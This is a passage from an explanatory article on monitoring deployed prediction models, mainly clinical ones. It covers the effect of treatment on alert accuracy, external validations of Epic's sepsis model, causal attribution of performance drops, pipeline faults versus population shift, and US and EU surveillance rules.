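The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random subset of flagged patients. If the hospital withheld 10 of the 100 alerts, all 10 patients would deteriorate, correctly suggesting that the alerts are reliable. But treatment would have saved about six of them, and the estimate would still be imprecise, with a Wilson interval from 72% to 100%. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once they are part of standard care. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the alerts help. A silent trial before launch avoids the problem.

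Evaluating the model only on untreated patients creates another bias. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that these are disproportionately patients the model rated low-risk. They adapted a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up evidence of a change over time, to account for this. They also simulated how too much trust in the model can delay detection. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain for checking its predictions.

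Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. Let *D* be deterioration, *A* an alert, and *C* the change in the overall rate of deterioration caused by the alerts. The share of alerts that would have been correct without the extra treatment is

P(*D*|*A*) − *C*/P(*A*).

Suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 admissions. Suppose also that the share of patients treated has risen from 5% to 15% since the model's launch, and that treatment lowers a patient's risk by 60 percentage points. Then *C* is −0.6 × (0.15 − 0.05) = −0.06, and the corrected share is 0.40 + 0.06/0.10 = 100%. If analysts thought the reduction was only 40 points, they would get 80%.

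The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, and analysts can't verify that they have measured everything that influenced the decision to treat. The method also requires a single prediction per patient and assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts. Its estimates were close to the true figures, but only in simulations.

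### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes software for health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

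At the alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of the total). In 183 of the 843, the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so about one in every 38 flagged hospitalizations involved a sepsis patient whom doctors might have overlooked.

Healthcare Innovation reported Epic's objection that the low threshold would produce more false positives. That could explain the many false alarms but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

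A warning is most useful if it comes before doctors suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations to test whether the model's warnings did:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
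| Only those before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these came before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The model also had less data about each patient early on, which may explain some of the drop. It was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. Epic replied that organizations with other workflows had reported benefits for patients.

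Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters. They set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
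|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. But most alerts were still false, and a threshold that suited one health system would have been wrong for another. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, in which patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

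The new version was already sending alerts during the study, while the old one ran silently. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could make the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct, which would favour the new version. A large bias is less likely because sepsis rates did not change after the new version's launch and the sites had already used alerts from the old one. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original model.

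### Attributing a drop to particular mechanisms

Once a team confirms that a model has become less accurate, it needs to know which change is responsible. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) attributes a change in the data to the mechanisms in a causal graph, but a large change in the data may hardly affect the model. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the loss of performance among those mechanisms.

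The graph splits the data into mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. The method calculates how well the model would do if only some of these mechanisms had changed. Suppose the model's accuracy at the hospital has fallen from 92% to 80%, and two mechanisms have changed: the mix of patients and the policy on who goes to intensive care. Accuracy would be 90% if only the patient mix had changed and 85% if only the policy had changed.

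If the mix changes first, performance drops by 2 points, and the policy change then lowers it by another 10. If the policy changes first, performance drops by 7 points, and the mix change then lowers it by another 5. Averaging over both orders assigns 3.5 points of the drop to the mix and 8.5 to the policy, which add up to the full 12. These averages are called Shapley values.

No hospital has data in which only one mechanism changed, so the method reweights old cases to simulate such data. This requires labelled cases from both periods, a correct causal graph whose variables are all measured, and old data that include every kind of case found in the new data. Data alone usually aren't enough to determine the graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same increase in error is attributed entirely to the input's mechanism if the input causes the label, and entirely to the label's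 mechanism if the label causes the input.

They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the US Midwest and moved to the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the performance gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 available southern patients or on the two datasets combined.

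A model can also appear to be failing when definitions change. As Butler and colleagues note, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Before searching for a cause, a team should check that the labels still mean the same thing.

### Separating population change from pipeline faults

The same change in a model's inputs can come from the world or from broken software. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a failed table lookup may have replaced their listening counts with zeros, which doesn't affect whether they plan to leave. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing the pipeline, the model, the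 decisions and the outside world in one causal map, so that engineers can trace a shift to its source. The paper does not test the idea.

In October 2026, Leest and colleagues presented a method that estimates the effect of both kinds of change without waiting for new labels:

1. Take older cases with known labels.
2. Reproduce each fault found in the pipeline's records. For example, if age is now missing for 60% of users, delete it for 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps as the live system does.
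3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on these cases and score it against the known labels.

Running the test again without one of the faults estimates how much its repair would gain.

The researchers added simulated faults to real datasets. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the faults caused missing values:

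| Estimate | Twelve benchmark datasets | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary reweighting on all inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce both kinds of change | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both was usually best. For loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. Accounting for the current population improved the estimated gain from repairs in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

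A simulation of 12 weeks at the music service showed how this could guide repairs. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many users, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a table of payment types would have helped the most. In week 12, refreshing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons. In most experiments, the researchers assumed that engineers had already found every fault, which real teams can't count on.

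### Regulatory duties and the choice of response

In the US, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve a change control plan, which specifies in advance how a manufacturer may update a model. Routine accuracy checks are less common. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (August 2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that surveillance is rarely mandatory. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

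EU law goes further, and its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to plan and run surveillance for every device on the market. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents. Organizations that use such systems must monitor them and keep their logs. The Act phases in these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

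A useful monitoring plan states in advance what will trigger action. In an example from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, the team reviews calibration and subgroup AUROC every quarter. They must revalidate the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the outcome shifts by more than 10%.

The right response depends on the cause. If the pipeline is broken, engineers should repair it rather than retrain the model, because a model retrained on faulty inputs may fail again once the inputs are fixed. If the population or the outcome has changed, the model needs recalibration or retraining, with labels that account for the effect of treatment. If the model is causing harm and nobody can correct it quickly, the team should withdraw it, at least temporarily. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that medical AI needs procedures for recall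 and withdrawal like those for drugs.

At the invented hospital, the model got worse because of the new unit. The hospital has nothing to repair, but its records from before June reflect a policy it no longer follows, so it should retrain the model on admissions from June onward. Until it has enough of them, doctors should decide without the model wherever its errors could delay care.
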